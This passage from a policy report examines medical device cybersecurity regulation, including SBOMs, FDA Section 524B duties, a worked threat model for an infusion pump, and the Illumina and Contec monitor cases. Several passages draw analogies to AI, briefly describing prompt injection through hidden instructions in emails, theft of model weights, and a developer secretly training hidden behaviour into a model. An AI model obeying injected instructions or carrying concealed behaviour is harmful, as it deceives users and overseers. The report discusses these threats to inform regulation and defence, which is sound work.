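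Congress then made the list compulsory in a spending law passed in December 2022, after members had introduced a device security bill, the PATCH Act, that March. The requirement took effect on March 29, 2023, and covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, according to *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*. The law requires manufacturers to give the list to the FDA but not to hospitals, and the FDA only encourages them to share it with users.

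The federal minimum has since grown. CISA (2025) released a draft for public comment, and in July 2026 it published a new version to replace the NTIA's (Smith, 2026, *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*). The new version has 17 fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component, according to Cybeats' *SBOM Minimum Elements*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) lists the component's license and its hash among the additions. A hash is a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The FDA's guidance of February 2026 still refers manufacturers to an NTIA document from 2021.

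### Attackers and trade secrets

Some manufacturers object that an SBOM shows attackers which flaws to try. An attacker who obtained the pump's list would indeed know to try the IPnet flaws, but attackers have other ways to find out. In October 2019 Armis released a free tool that could detect any device using IPnet, whatever its operating system, and an intruder on a hospital network could have run it as easily as the hospital. An SBOM could still help someone plan an attack before getting onto the network, which is a reason to give it to customers and regulators without posting it publicly.

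Manufacturers also worry about trade secrets. An SBOM lists a product's components but does not reveal the code that makes it distinctive. The FDA does not require source code in premarket submissions either. The list might still tell a competitor something about how a device works, but hospitals can hardly protect equipment without knowing what software it contains.

The balance is different for a company that keeps model weights on its own servers. A hospital needs the pump's SBOM because the hospital has to isolate or update the pump. Customers of a hosted AI model cannot patch the developer's servers, so they would gain little from a list of the software on them, and a thief might gain a good deal. A regulator could instead require the developer to keep the list up to date and show it to inspectors. Such a list would help the developer find vulnerable software around the weights, but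 not the cause of a jailbreak, which can succeed even when every listed component is working as designed. (Bills of materials for AI models, which also cover training data, are a separate proposal.)

### How accurate SBOMs are

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that the lists are incomplete. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 projects in Rust, another programming language. They checked the output against each project's lockfile, a file that records the exact version of every component the project uses. The generators found the following average shares of the components:

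| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures are less serious than they look because Syft and Trivy often leave out components that programmers use only to build and test software. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 components needed to run the product and none of the 4,930 used only in development. A hospital cares mostly about the components that run in the device, though attackers have also targeted development tools. The generators also sometimes gave the same component different names, which could make a hospital's search miss a listed component.

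When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. For medical devices this is a more worrying result, because older device software is often written in C, whose projects usually have no lockfile. A component like IPnet that arrived inside a purchased operating system would not appear in a lockfile anyway.

Wang and colleagues did include C and C++, along with Java and Python. They ran six generators on 3,287 projects in October 2024 and again a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs. The generators' average agreement about which packages a project contained ranged from 7.84% to 12.77%, depending on the language. The gaps remained after a year of updates, and a generator's newer version often produced different results from its earlier one.

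Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the SBOMs that GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source software, generates automatically. Across 10,000 projects in ten languages, none met the NTIA minimum, because the supplier's name was missing. Prado and colleagues' three generators never filled in that field either. The omission matters less for finding flaws, because a search relies mainly on the component's name, version and identifier. Missing version numbers are more serious, and Bhuiyan and colleagues found that the availability of version numbers varied greatly between languages. The longer federal list may widen the gap between what the rule requires and what the tools produce. According to Pape (2026), in *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels*, two researchers said that today's tools could not produce everything CISA now asks for.

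All three studies tested public code, not the software inside medical devices. A manufacturer's SBOM may be much better than these results suggest, because the manufacturer knows its own product and can correct a generator's output by hand. It may also be worse, because the software is older. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a participant from a large organization said it was hard to produce SBOMs for products more than a dozen years old with code from embedded systems. Others said some suppliers sent SBOMs that did not match the software delivered, or that made it look free of security problems.

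### Whether hospitals use them

There is less evidence on how SBOMs are used, and little of it concerns hospitals. In a Linux Foundation survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 90% of 341 organizations had SBOM strategies under way or planned. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* notes that researchers who interviewed ten people in the Italian software industry found low adoption. The two findings are compatible because the survey counted plans. Neither shows how often hospitals have used SBOMs to find vulnerable devices.

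A typical US hospital reportedly has more than 3,850 connected medical devices, according to Deb and colleagues, far more than the five in the example, so its staff would need software that reads the SBOMs and matches them to an accurate inventory. Many devices also stay in use for decades, after their manufacturers have stopped supporting them. If a device was sold before the 2023 duty took effect, the hospital may still have to ask the manufacturer about the component, or scan the network and hope to recognize it, as hospitals did in 2019.

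## Section 524B and the threat model

Section 524B turned some of the FDA's security advice into legal duties, including the duty to supply a software list. Its text fills less than a page of the US Code, and most of the detail manufacturers work from is still in FDA guidance.

### From the PATCH Act to the omnibus

Representatives Michael Burgess (R-TX) and Angie Craig (D-MN) introduced the Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care (PATCH) Act on March 15, 2022. Senators Bill Cassidy and Tammy Baldwin introduced a companion bill on March 31 (Ripon Advance, *Cassidy, Burgess offer bipartisan, bicameral bill to protect, update healthcare cybersecurity*, 2022). Hospitals backed the legislation, and the American Hospital Association argued that manufacturers should be accountable for building security into their products and updating them (AHA, 2022). During the WannaCry attack, hospitals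 had been unable to patch scanners because vendors controlled the software.

Congress enacted a narrower version of the PATCH Act as part of the omnibus spending act of December 29, 2022. The table compares the House bill, U.S. Congress' *Protecting and Transforming Cyber Health Care Act of 2022* (2022), with the law as printed in the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*.

| Subject | PATCH Act | Section 524B |
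|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | Any device that includes software or is meant to connect to the internet | Devices that include software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats |
| Duration of patches | The device's whole life | No stated period |
| Recipient of the SBOM | The FDA and, on the likeliest reading, users | The FDA |
| Power to reject a 510(k) over security | Stated expressly | Not stated, though the FDA keeps its existing powers |
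| Illegal conduct after sale | Breaking any of the section's requirements | Breaking the requirements on secure processes and patches |

The change to how long manufacturers must provide patches hurt hospitals most. The law requires manufacturers to make patches available but sets no minimum period, and hospitals keep some equipment for decades.

Section 524B took effect on March 29, 2023, 90 days after the omnibus act, and covers only submissions made from that date. The next day the FDA announced that before October 1 it would generally not refuse a submission solely because it lacked the new information, and would work with the manufacturer to fill the gaps. The agency expected manufacturers to have had enough time to prepare by then, according to its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

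Congress also told the FDA to review its premarket guidance within two years, in consultation with CISA and after hearing from manufacturers, hospitals, independent repair companies and patient advocates. The agency has issued three versions since the law passed:

- On September 27, 2023, it replaced the 2014 guidance with a much fuller account of the evidence it wanted to see.
- On June 27, 2025, it added a section on Section 524B, which it had published in draft in March 2024.
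- On February 3, 2026, it updated the guidance to fit new manufacturing rules that had taken effect the day before. Those rules incorporate ISO 13485, an international standard for managing the quality of medical devices.

The FDA classed the 2025 version as deregulatory, although it added a section. It does save some manufacturers work. A company that changes only a device's materials or sterilization method can refer to its earlier security plan and report briefly on any dangerous flaws, though it must still supply an SBOM.

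### What the law requires and what the FDA recommends

Section 524B applies to anyone who files a premarket submission for a cyber device. Such a device must have "the ability to connect to the internet," which the FDA interprets broadly. A USB port that a technician uses once a year is enough, even if the manufacturer never meant the device to go online, because somebody could connect it. The duties depend on the filing, so the section does not cover a low-risk device that needs no submission, however many connections it has. It also does not cover an older device until its manufacturer makes a change that needs the FDA's permission.

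| Duty | What the statute requires | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Submit a plan to monitor, identify and address flaws after sale "in a reasonable time", including coordinated disclosure | Name the people responsible, the sources they will watch, the schedule for testing and the way customers will hear about patches |
| Secure processes and patches | Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and make patches available | Supply a threat model, risk assessment, architecture diagrams, test reports and patching figures |
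| SBOM | Give the FDA a list that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components | Make it machine-readable, add each component's support status, and share it with users |
| Further rules | Comply with any other security requirements that the FDA sets by regulation | Nothing specific |

The plan covers flaws that outsiders report and flaws that the manufacturer finds. The FDA expects the manufacturer to have a procedure for telling hospitals about the flaws it finds, as well as a commitment to answer researchers.

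Manufacturers must patch "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risk, meaning an unacceptable danger to patients, as soon as possible and outside that cycle. The statute sets no number of days for either. The FDA lets the cycle vary with the danger, so a surgical robot would usually need more frequent updates than a connected thermometer, but it notes that an attacker can use even a thermometer to reach more dangerous equipment.

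The phrase "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" is awkward because the FDA says an "unacceptable" vulnerability may carry only a controlled risk, which its guidance defines as an acceptable one. The agency reasons that software left without updates for years becomes hard to support, so the manufacturer may be unable to fix a serious flaw quickly when one appears. On this reading, manufacturers have to keep software updated even when the risk to patients is acceptable.

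Section 524B also requires the device's "related systems" to be secure, which the FDA interprets to include the manufacturer's update servers and the device's connections to the hospital network. An otherwise secure pump would therefore fail to meet the requirement if it accepted software from a poorly guarded server.

The FDA's power to add rules could be the most important part of Section 524B in the long run. But the agency has no obligation to use it, and its 2026 guidance still relies on recommendations. Guidance is easier to revise than rules, as the FDA showed by issuing three versions in under three years. However, it leaves manufacturers free to propose another method.

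### Why manufacturers model threats

Section 524B mentions threats once, in its definition of a cyber device, and does not mention threat modeling. Threat modeling means working out who could attack a system, how, and with what effect, then choosing a defense for each threat. The FDA recommends that manufacturers do this throughout the design process and submit the results.

The law requires manufacturers to show reasonable assurance that a device is secure, and it is hard to show that defenses are adequate without first stating what they defend against. Jung and Son go further and conclude that, in practice, manufacturers have to follow the relevant guidance to get permission to sell, even though it is formally nonbinding. Jung has prepared submissions in the United States, South Korea and the European Union, so the judgment carries some weight. However, their study compared documents and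 did not count how often the FDA accepted an alternative, which the agency's text allows if it satisfies the law. A manufacturer that chose an alternative would have to explain an unfamiliar method to a reviewer and wait for the answer before launching its product.

The threat model is also useful after a device is sold. When a researcher reports a flaw, engineers with an up-to-date model can quickly see which functions the flaw affects. Without one, they have to reconstruct the design first, and hospitals wait longer for an answer.

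### One forged dose command

In a hypothetical example, an infusion pump receives orders over a hospital's wireless network. A nurse enters a dose at a workstation, a server sends the command, and the pump changes its rate. The threat model starts with a map of everything connected to the pump, including the manufacturer's update server and the USB port that technicians use.

The manufacturer then states its assumptions. The FDA recommends assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker controls the one the pump uses and can alter, block, or replay messages. The assumption is severe, but the manufacturer does not run the hospital's network and cannot know what else is on it. Under this assumption, the manufacturer also cannot solve the problem by telling the hospital to install a firewall.

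Suppose a patient is receiving morphine at 2 milligrams an hour, and the attacker sends a command for 20. If the pump obeys any correctly formatted message, the patient receives ten times the intended dose and may stop breathing. Keeping the format secret would not help for long. The FDA warns that an intruder can easily imitate such a scheme once someone has worked it out.

The manufacturer's main defense is a message authentication code. The server and the pump share a secret key, which is a long random number. For each command, the server puts the key and the message through a standard calculation and attaches the result. The pump repeats the calculation and carries out the command only if the results match. An attacker who changes a 2 to a 20 cannot produce the matching code without the key. If the code is 128 bits long, a random guess has about one chance in 3.4 × 10³⁸ of being right.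 A checksum, which devices use to catch errors caused by radio noise, would not stop this attack because anyone can calculate it.

The attacker could still resend a genuine message. Suppose a nurse ordered 6 milligrams an hour after an operation and reduced the rate to 2 the next day. An attacker who had recorded the first order, with its valid code, could send it again. To prevent this, the pump issues a new random number before each command, and the server uses that number when it calculates the code. The recorded order's code was calculated with an old number, so the pump rejects it.

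For commands that could cause harm, the FDA also recommends requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch. The manufacturer could make the pump wait for a nurse to press a button at the bedside before any dose increase. This takes staff time, and a designer would have to consider emergencies in which a patient needs more of a drug immediately.

Testers then take control of a trial network and try the attacks. They change a digit, remove the code, replay an old order and send thousands of malformed messages. The pump passes if, during every attack, it keeps delivering 2 milligrams an hour, records the attempt and alerts staff. In the submission, the manufacturer links each threat to its defense and each defense to its test, so a reviewer can spot any threat that lacks a defense or a test.

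Some risk remains even if every test succeeds:

| Attacker's action | Defense | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a dose command | Authentication code | Very small while the key stays secret |
| Replays an old command | New random number for each command | Very small while the key stays secret |
| Blocks an order to stop the drug | Alarm when the pump loses contact with the server | The drug continues until staff respond |
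| Takes over the server and sends valid commands | Bedside button and a maximum rate fixed in the pump | A hurried nurse approves a wrong dose below the maximum |
| Extracts the key from a discarded pump | Different key for every pump | The attacker can forge commands only to that pump |

The manufacturer decides whether it can accept the risks in the last column, and it tells hospitals about any they need to manage. The FDA calls this risk transfer and considers it appropriate only if the manufacturer has assessed and explained the risk. It also asks manufacturers to consider whether the user can take on the task. For example, a hospital can arrange for someone to answer a pump's alarm, but a patient using the same pump at home may not be able to.

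The same exercise works fairly well for stolen model weights. The weights are a file, attackers would reach it through servers and employees' accounts, and engineers can test many of the defenses. The exercise works less well for prompt injection. The pump can check a command's origin because only one server should ever send it, in a fixed format. An AI system that reads its user's email takes in ordinary text and hidden instructions together, and both may be in an email from a genuine sender. The developer can list the threat and limit the damage, for example by asking the user to confirm a payment, much as the nurse confirms a dose. But the developer has no equivalent of the authentication code, so the remaining risk would be much larger.

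### Four views of the same pump

The FDA asks manufacturers to present a device's security architecture in four "views", each consisting of diagrams and an explanation. For the fictional pump they would contain the following:

- The global system view maps the pump and everything it connects to, including the hospital's network and the manufacturer's servers.
- The multi-patient harm view deals with attacks on many devices at once. A forged command to one pump endangers one patient, but an intruder on a server that controls 300 pumps could endanger 300. The FDA's own example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few nurses to watch every patient.
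- The updatability and patchability view follows a patch from the manufacturer's server to the pump, including any equipment on the way that the manufacturer does not control. An attacker who could interfere with this route could install harmful software, so the pump should accept only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. It should also refuse unauthorized returns to older versions, which may have flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed.
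- The security use case views cover each function that an attacker could misuse to harm a patient, such as setting a dose or sounding an alarm, and states such as starting up and standby.

A device with only a USB port needs fewer use case views than one connected to a network and a cloud service. The FDA wants enough detail for a reviewer to follow a command from one part of the system to another and see what protects it at each step. That includes how the parts create and store their keys, and what happens if a connection breaks halfway through a message. A manufacturer does not need to repeat information already in its threat model, but it should explain why it has left out a view. The FDA asks for fewer documents for devices still in clinical trials.

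### Exploitability in place of likelihood

Engineers usually assess a device's ordinary failures by combining the probability of harm with its severity. For security, the FDA replaces probability with exploitability because, it argues, nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or a model. It also uses exploitability to assess flaws found after sale.

Suppose a hospital pump freezes when it receives a particular malformed message, and radio noise produces that message once in 10 million hours of use. A hospital running 300 of these pumps day and night would see one freeze about every four years, and the manufacturer might reasonably leave the bug unfixed. But an attacker who discovers the message can send it to all 300 pumps in a minute.

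Before sale, a manufacturer can either assume the worst case and defend against it, or justify a lower exploitability rating that will hold for the device's whole life. A low rating is hard to justify because attacks tend to get easier, and the FDA expects that a flaw a skilled tester can exploit today will be easier for attackers to exploit later. The agency also wants manufacturers to design out any flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

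A manufacturer that assesses exploitability without considering whether anyone wants to attack may spend money on defenses against an attack that nobody will try. This matters less during design than it does later. An authentication code adds some engineering work and poses little danger to the patient, so the manufacturer can justify it without a precise estimate of the threat. The doctors deciding on the 2017 pacemaker update needed such an estimate because the update carried its own risk.

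Developers guarding model weights are closer to the pump designer's position. RAND knew of only one or two leaks of leading models in 2024, far too few to estimate a rate from. Developers can still ask how hard a theft would be for a given attacker, and they can improve their defenses without putting a patient at risk.

### Penetration tests

Penetration testers look for weaknesses in a product and try to exploit them, as an attacker would. For the pump, they might combine two minor flaws, reading the memory through a forgotten service port and then using what they found to forge a command. Tests that check each defense separately could miss this combination.

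The FDA asks manufacturers to submit a report on their security testing that covers the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the testing, the methods and the findings. These details help a reviewer judge how much weight to give a clean result. A month of testing by outside specialists would be much stronger evidence of security than two days of testing by the engineers who designed the device. The testers may be the manufacturer's employees, but the manufacturer should explain how independent they are of the designers, and the FDA considers outside testers necessary in some cases. A manufacturer that uses outside testers should submit their original report, so that it cannot pass on only a favorable summary.

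A manufacturer can put off fixing a flaw if it judges the current risk acceptable. It should then tell the FDA when it will release the fix, whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it and how long it will take to reach them. The FDA also recommends testing at regular intervals after release, such as every year. Even a good test cannot show that no flaws remain, so the agency considers test results together with the design documents and the manufacturer's plan for handling flaws found later.

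### Patching in numbers

The FDA recommends that manufacturers track three figures: the percentage of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from finding a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from the patch's release until every device in use has it. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has found four flaws:

| Flaw | Days from discovery to patch | Days from patch to last pump updated |
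|---|---|---|
| Forged service message | 30 | 90 |
| Outdated encryption component | 60 | 210 |
| Poorly stored password | 120 | 300 |
| Fault in the wireless chip | No patch yet | No patch yet |

The manufacturer has patched 75% of the flaws. On average, it took 70 days to produce a patch and another 200 days for the patch to reach the last pump, so some patients were still using a vulnerable pump 270 days after the flaw was discovered. Hospitals may have been slow to install the patch, or the manufacturer may have made installation difficult. The FDA asks for the delivery time only "to the extent known", since a manufacturer may not know when hospitals installed the patch.

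A reviewer needs to read the figures together. The unpatched flaw lowers the percentage patched but does not affect the averages. If the manufacturer fixes it after 400 days, the percentage rises to 100, but the average time to a patch more than doubles, to about 153 days. A company could therefore keep its average low by leaving its hardest flaw unpatched. The averages also give a trivial flaw the same weight as a deadly one.

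The FDA asks for these figures in premarket submissions and in the annual reports that manufacturers file for devices with premarket approval. A company with no earlier version on the market will have none to report. For a pump cleared through the 510(k) route, the agency might not see them until the manufacturer makes another premarket submission.

### Refusal, rejection and the prohibited act

The FDA can first stop a device when it receives the manufacturer's submission. Since October 2023, manufacturers have had to submit almost all 510(k) files through an electronic form called eSTAR. If the cybersecurity section contains inaccurate answers or lacks the relevant attachments, the agency puts the submission on hold. This check is for completeness, so a bad threat model could pass it.

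Reviewers examine the substance later. In a 510(k) review, they can find that a device is not substantially equivalent to its predicate because the device's security is inadequate, as in the FDA's example of the nursing-station alarm. They consider changes since the predicate reached the market, including whether suppliers have stopped supporting a component. After such a finding, the manufacturer cannot sell the device on the basis of that submission.

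The PATCH Act would have stated this power expressly. The final law does not, so a manufacturer might argue that Congress considered the power and rejected it. That argument is weak because Congress also provided that Section 524B does not affect the FDA's existing authority over safety and effectiveness, which may include security. The FDA interprets this to mean that it can consider security when deciding on any device. The provision also mentions devices cleared or approved before the law passed, so the FDA can still act on them under its general powers.

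After a device is sold, the FDA relies on the U.S. Code's list of prohibited acts, which includes failing to comply with the paragraph of Section 524B on secure processes and patches. A manufacturer that refuses to make a patch available for a critical flaw therefore breaks the law. The prohibition does not cover the paragraphs on the disclosure plan and the SBOM, which the FDA enforces mainly by withholding permission to sell. A manufacturer that lets its SBOM go out of date after clearance ignores a recommendation but does not commit this offense. Older law may still apply. For example, the FDA warns that a device whose labeling contains too little security information may count as misbranded.

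All these duties fall on the "sponsor" of a submission. If a developer never sells its model weights, lawmakers would have to attach the duties to some other event, such as training.

### Rules in the European Union and South Korea

European device law has no separate chapter on cybersecurity, and manufacturers have to infer its requirements from general safety rules and official guidance. Independent organizations called notified bodies check higher-risk devices. Jung and Son report that the European guidance still defines security risk by the probability and severity of harm, an approach the FDA has dropped. According to the software vendor ICS, medical devices are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, the wider EU law on the security of digital products. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding explicit cybersecurity requirements to the device rules. According to the law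 firm Osborne Clarke, the draft would also require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Another law firm, Mason Hayes & Curran, noted that the European Parliament and the Council still had to consider the proposal and could change it.

South Korea has gone further on reporting. Its Digital Medical Products Act took effect on January 24, 2025, according to JNM Global's *Korea MFDS, Establishment of the Enforcement Rule* (2025). Manufacturers and importers must monitor and address vulnerabilities to "electronic intrusion", which includes hacking, viruses and high-powered electromagnetic waves, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). Manufacturers must report intrusions to the ministry that licenses devices, to healthcare providers and to users. The United States has no such duty specific to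 cybersecurity, so the FDA may never learn of an attack that injures nobody. Jung and Son expect the breadth of the Korean duty to create a gap between the policy's intent and practice.

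## Illumina, Contec and the limits of enforcement and patching

Four weeks after Section 524B took effect, the FDA warned laboratories about a serious flaw in Illumina's gene sequencers. The new law did not cover them because they were already on the market. Two years later, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims about the sequencers' security. The Justice Department obtained the settlement under a much older law against defrauding the government.

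### Illumina's gene sequencers

Doctors use gene sequencers, which read the DNA in a sample, to diagnose genetic conditions, and scientists use them in research. Illumina has about 80% of the market. On April 27, 2023, the FDA warned in *Illumina Cybersecurity Vulnerability Affecting the Universal Copy Service Software May Present Risks* that an intruder could remotely take control of several Illumina models and make them give false results or none. False results might be worse, since a laboratory would notice a machine that had stopped working.

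CISA's *Illumina Universal Copy Service*, the accompanying technical advisory, gave one of the flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0. Illumina had reported the flaws to the government. It wrote to customers on April 5 and supplied a patch. Neither the company nor the FDA had received any report of an attack. In July the FDA categorized Illumina's actions as a Class II recall, the middle of three grades.

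On these facts, the disclosure system had worked much as the FDA intended. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director responsible for managing products already on sale, gave a less flattering account when she sued the company under the False Claims Act on September 8, 2023. The law penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money, and it lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of whatever the government recovers.

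Castro (2025), in *Whistleblower who said biotech manufacturer defrauded federal agencies settles lawsuit*, summarized Lenore's 72-page complaint against Illumina. Lenore alleged that the company had written passwords into its software in readable text and had given thousands of ordinary users more control over the machines than they needed. According to the complaint, Illumina recalled a product in 2022 only after a customer, the drug company Roche, found a flaw that Illumina had not tested for. Another product allegedly went on sale three days after an internal report concluded that a disgruntled employee with access to the local network could probably hack it. Lenore said that managers ignored her concerns and reprimanded her for raising them before she lost her job in what Illumina called a restructuring.

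The government took up part of this case, contending in the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* that Illumina had submitted false claims to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023. It alleged that Illumina had neglected security when designing and monitoring its products, given its security staff too few resources, left known design weaknesses in place, and falsely told buyers that its software met international and US government security standards.

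The government argued that the claims were false "regardless of whether any actual cybersecurity breaches occurred", because the agencies had paid for a level of security that the machines did not have. It did not allege that anyone had broken into a machine. Lawyers at Covington wrote on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy, that the absence of a breach should still affect whether the government can prove damages, and how large they are. A court would have had to decide how much less an insecure sequencer was worth than a secure one when nobody had attacked it.

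Settling let both sides avoid that calculation. Of the $9.8 million, $4.3 million was restitution, and Lenore received $1.9 million, or about 19% of the total. Illumina denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them. A spokesperson told Castro that the company had fixed the security issues for its customers between 2022 and 2024, and had settled to avoid the cost and distraction of a lawsuit. The settlement was less than one day's sales for Illumina, which had revenue of $4.37 billion in the previous year. The legal bills, the two-year investigation and the publicity may have mattered more.

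### What the False Claims Act could reach

Almost all the conduct in the case came before Section 524B took effect, and many of Illumina's machines would have been hard to cover anyway. Some models were labeled for research use only, and manufacturers do not normally need the FDA's permission to sell such equipment. Section 524B does not apply without a submission, even though the FDA acknowledged that some laboratories might be using research instruments for clinical tests.

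Liability under the False Claims Act depends instead on a sale to the government and a false claim for payment, regardless of when the FDA cleared the product or whether it needed clearance. Orrick's *Medical Devices, Cybersecurity & The False Claims Act* (2025) called the settlement the first of its kind. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) counted only one significant health care case among that year's cybersecurity settlements, most of which involved defense contractors.

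Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, expects Section 524B to make such cases easier to bring. *From Vulnerability to Violation* argues that investigators can now compare the facts with the express statements about security that manufacturers must make to the FDA. The article also describes the Illumina case as relying on the FDA's quality rules for manufacturers. The settlement agreement refers to inadequate "quality systems" but does not cite any FDA rule or mention Section 524B.

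The Act has weaknesses as a way of making products secure. It applies only if the government buys the product or pays in some other way, and only if the company knows that its claim is false. A manufacturer that promises little therefore faces less legal risk than one that promises a lot and falls short. Someone also has to discover the false claim, and in this case it was a manager with access to internal reports. Illumina paid more than nine years after the earliest sales in the case, and the agreement does not require it to repair any machines or change how it designs new ones.

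Still, this kind of enforcement suits the theft of model weights better than a rule that applies only after someone is injured. If an AI developer told a federal agency that it stored its weights according to a named security standard, knowing that it did not, the government could sue before any theft occurred. For deployed systems, much would depend on the wording of the promise. A court could check whether a developer had run the tests it claimed to have run, but could not easily test a promise of "strong protection" against prompt injection. In both cases, this enforcement would not cover developers that sold nothing to the government.

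### Contec's patient monitors

Illumina reported its own flaws and wrote a patch. Contec Medical Systems, based in China, was much slower to cooperate. Its CMS8000 bedside monitor tracks heart rhythm, blood oxygen, blood pressure, temperature and breathing. Hospitals, clinics and patients at home use it in the United States and the European Union. Other companies sell it under their own names, including Epsimed, as the MN-120.

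CISA's 2022 advisory *Contec Health CMS8000* listed five flaws that a security company had found in the monitor. An intruder could crash every CMS8000 on a network with one malformed message, and staff would have to restart them by hand. A person with brief access to a monitor could load altered software from a USB stick. Contec had not responded to CISA's requests to work on the problems. The advisory could only suggest precautions, such as keeping the monitors behind a firewall, and invite users to contact the company.

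By late 2024 Contec was cooperating, at least in part. After an outside researcher reported a flaw, the company sent CISA draft fixes on November 9 and December 17. The researcher had also noticed strange network traffic, and CISA's staff looked into it while they were checking the drafts. They found a routine in the monitor's software that worked as follows:

1. The monitor switched on its network port, even if it had been disabled.
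2. It tried to open a shared folder on a computer at one fixed internet address, which was registered to a university and not to Contec.
3. If the folder contained a file named "monitor", the device copied everything in the folder over its own programs.
4. It disconnected, without having checked who wrote the files and without recording what had changed.

Anyone who controlled a computer at that address could therefore replace the software on a patient's monitor. A separate routine sent patient data to the same address after the monitor started up. To test it, CISA's researchers built a simulated network, created a fictional patient and attached real sensors. The monitor connected to their stand-in for the address and immediately began sending the patient's details and readings. When they used the real address, they saw the monitor try to connect but observed no communication.

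Contec's first draft fix left the copying routine in place. The second removed the command that switched on the monitor's network port at startup, but this did not help because the copying routine switched the port on itself.

CISA and the FDA issued warnings about Contec patient monitors on January 30, 2025. The FDA knew of no attacks, injuries or deaths. It advised hospitals to unplug the monitors' network cables and turn off any wireless connection, or to stop using the monitors if staff relied on watching patients from another room. The FDA also said in *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) that it had authorized these monitors only for wired connections, although some on the market had Wi-Fi or cellular links. Premarket review protects patients only if the product sold matches the one reviewed.

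### Backdoor or poor design

The government called the routine a backdoor, which the FDA defines as functionality hidden from users that can let an outsider get around a device's security. Claroty, a company that sells security for hospital equipment, agreed with the government on most of what the software did but interpreted it differently. Its researchers bought a CMS8000, removed the memory chip and examined the software. Their paper, *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, concluded that the routine was probably a dangerously designed update function.

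| Feature | CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) | Claroty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed internet address | It belongs to a university, and using a bare number instead of a registered name makes the owner easier to deny | Contec's manuals print the address and tell hospitals to give it to their own central monitoring computer |
| Copying files without checks | No normal update system would work this way | It is a real update system, and a very risky one |
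| How copying starts | The connection is automated | In Claroty's tests, copying started only when someone pressed a button while the monitor was starting |
| Sending patient data | Data go to an outside address | Data go to the hospital's central computer if the hospital has followed the manual |

Claroty's explanation is that Contec made a basic mistake in setting up the network. Equipment inside a building should use internet addresses reserved for private networks, but Contec chose a public one. If a hospital had given its own computer that address, the monitor would send the readings there. Otherwise, the monitor would try to connect to the address over the open internet.

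The manuals are good evidence against a secret spying operation, since a company hiding a connection would have little reason to print it in the instructions. GCVE's *CVE-2025-0626* (2025), a public database entry for the flaw, records that the copying starts when someone tries to update the monitor from its menu. This fits Claroty's account, but the entry concludes that the behavior "could serve as a backdoor". Claroty did not explain why Contec chose an address that belonged to a university. A manufacturer could also disguise a backdoor as careless work, so the software alone cannot show what its programmers intended.

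Both sides thought the monitors were dangerous. Claroty had taken one over at a conference in 2022 by impersonating the address, and had shown that an attacker could fake a patient's vital signs. It found no server offering files at the real address, but noted that someone could set one up later. The two sides differed more on what hospitals should do. Claroty recommended blocking the whole group of addresses at the hospital's firewall, so that staff could keep using the central computer, and replacing the monitors unless Contec changed the software. The FDA's advice to unplug the monitors was safer for a clinic with nobody to manage a firewall, but hospitals that followed it lost remote monitoring.

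Section 524B would probably have exposed the design in a new device, whether or not Contec meant any harm. The FDA's patchability view covers how a device checks that an update is genuine, and the CMS8000 made no such check. But a manufacturer with something to hide could leave the routine out of its diagrams. A software list names only components and would not reveal the routine either, so the FDA would have to depend on penetration testers to find it.

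Hidden behavior would be even harder to find in an AI model. CISA's researchers could read each of the monitor's commands, and experts still disagreed about their purpose. A model's weights contain no comparable list of commands, so an inspector who suspected a developer of training in a secret behavior would have to look for it mainly by testing.

### A patch that removed the network

Contec released a patch that the FDA announced on July 2, 2025, 153 days after the public warnings and nearly eight months after the first draft. The patch removed all of the monitor's networking, so a nurse could still read a patient's vital signs at the bedside but could no longer watch several patients from a central station.

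The patch closed the route an attacker would use and was more dependable than asking staff to leave a cable unplugged. It was most useful for monitors with wireless connections that hospitals could not turn off. But hospitals lost a function they had paid for. Installation also required specialized expertise, so the FDA told patients, caregivers and health care providers not to attempt it. Hospitals' technical staff had to email Contec for the software and instructions.

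A manufacturer can nearly always make a device safer by removing the functions an attacker could use, but this is a poor remedy when patients need them. Developers of deployed AI systems face a similar choice. Blocking an assistant from sending email stops a prompt injection from making it send any, but also stops the user from sending email with it. A regulator that required only the elimination of a risk would have to accept that answer, so it should also consider how much usefulness a fix removes.

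Contec also faced legal action outside the FDA's security rules. The Florida Attorney General took action against Contec and Epsimed under the state's consumer protection law, accusing them of misrepresenting the monitor's quality and omitting its security flaws. As with Illumina, the accusation concerned what the companies had told customers. Consumer law does not require a government purchase, so it can cover sales to private clinics and individuals that the False Claims Act cannot.

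### Devices sold before the law

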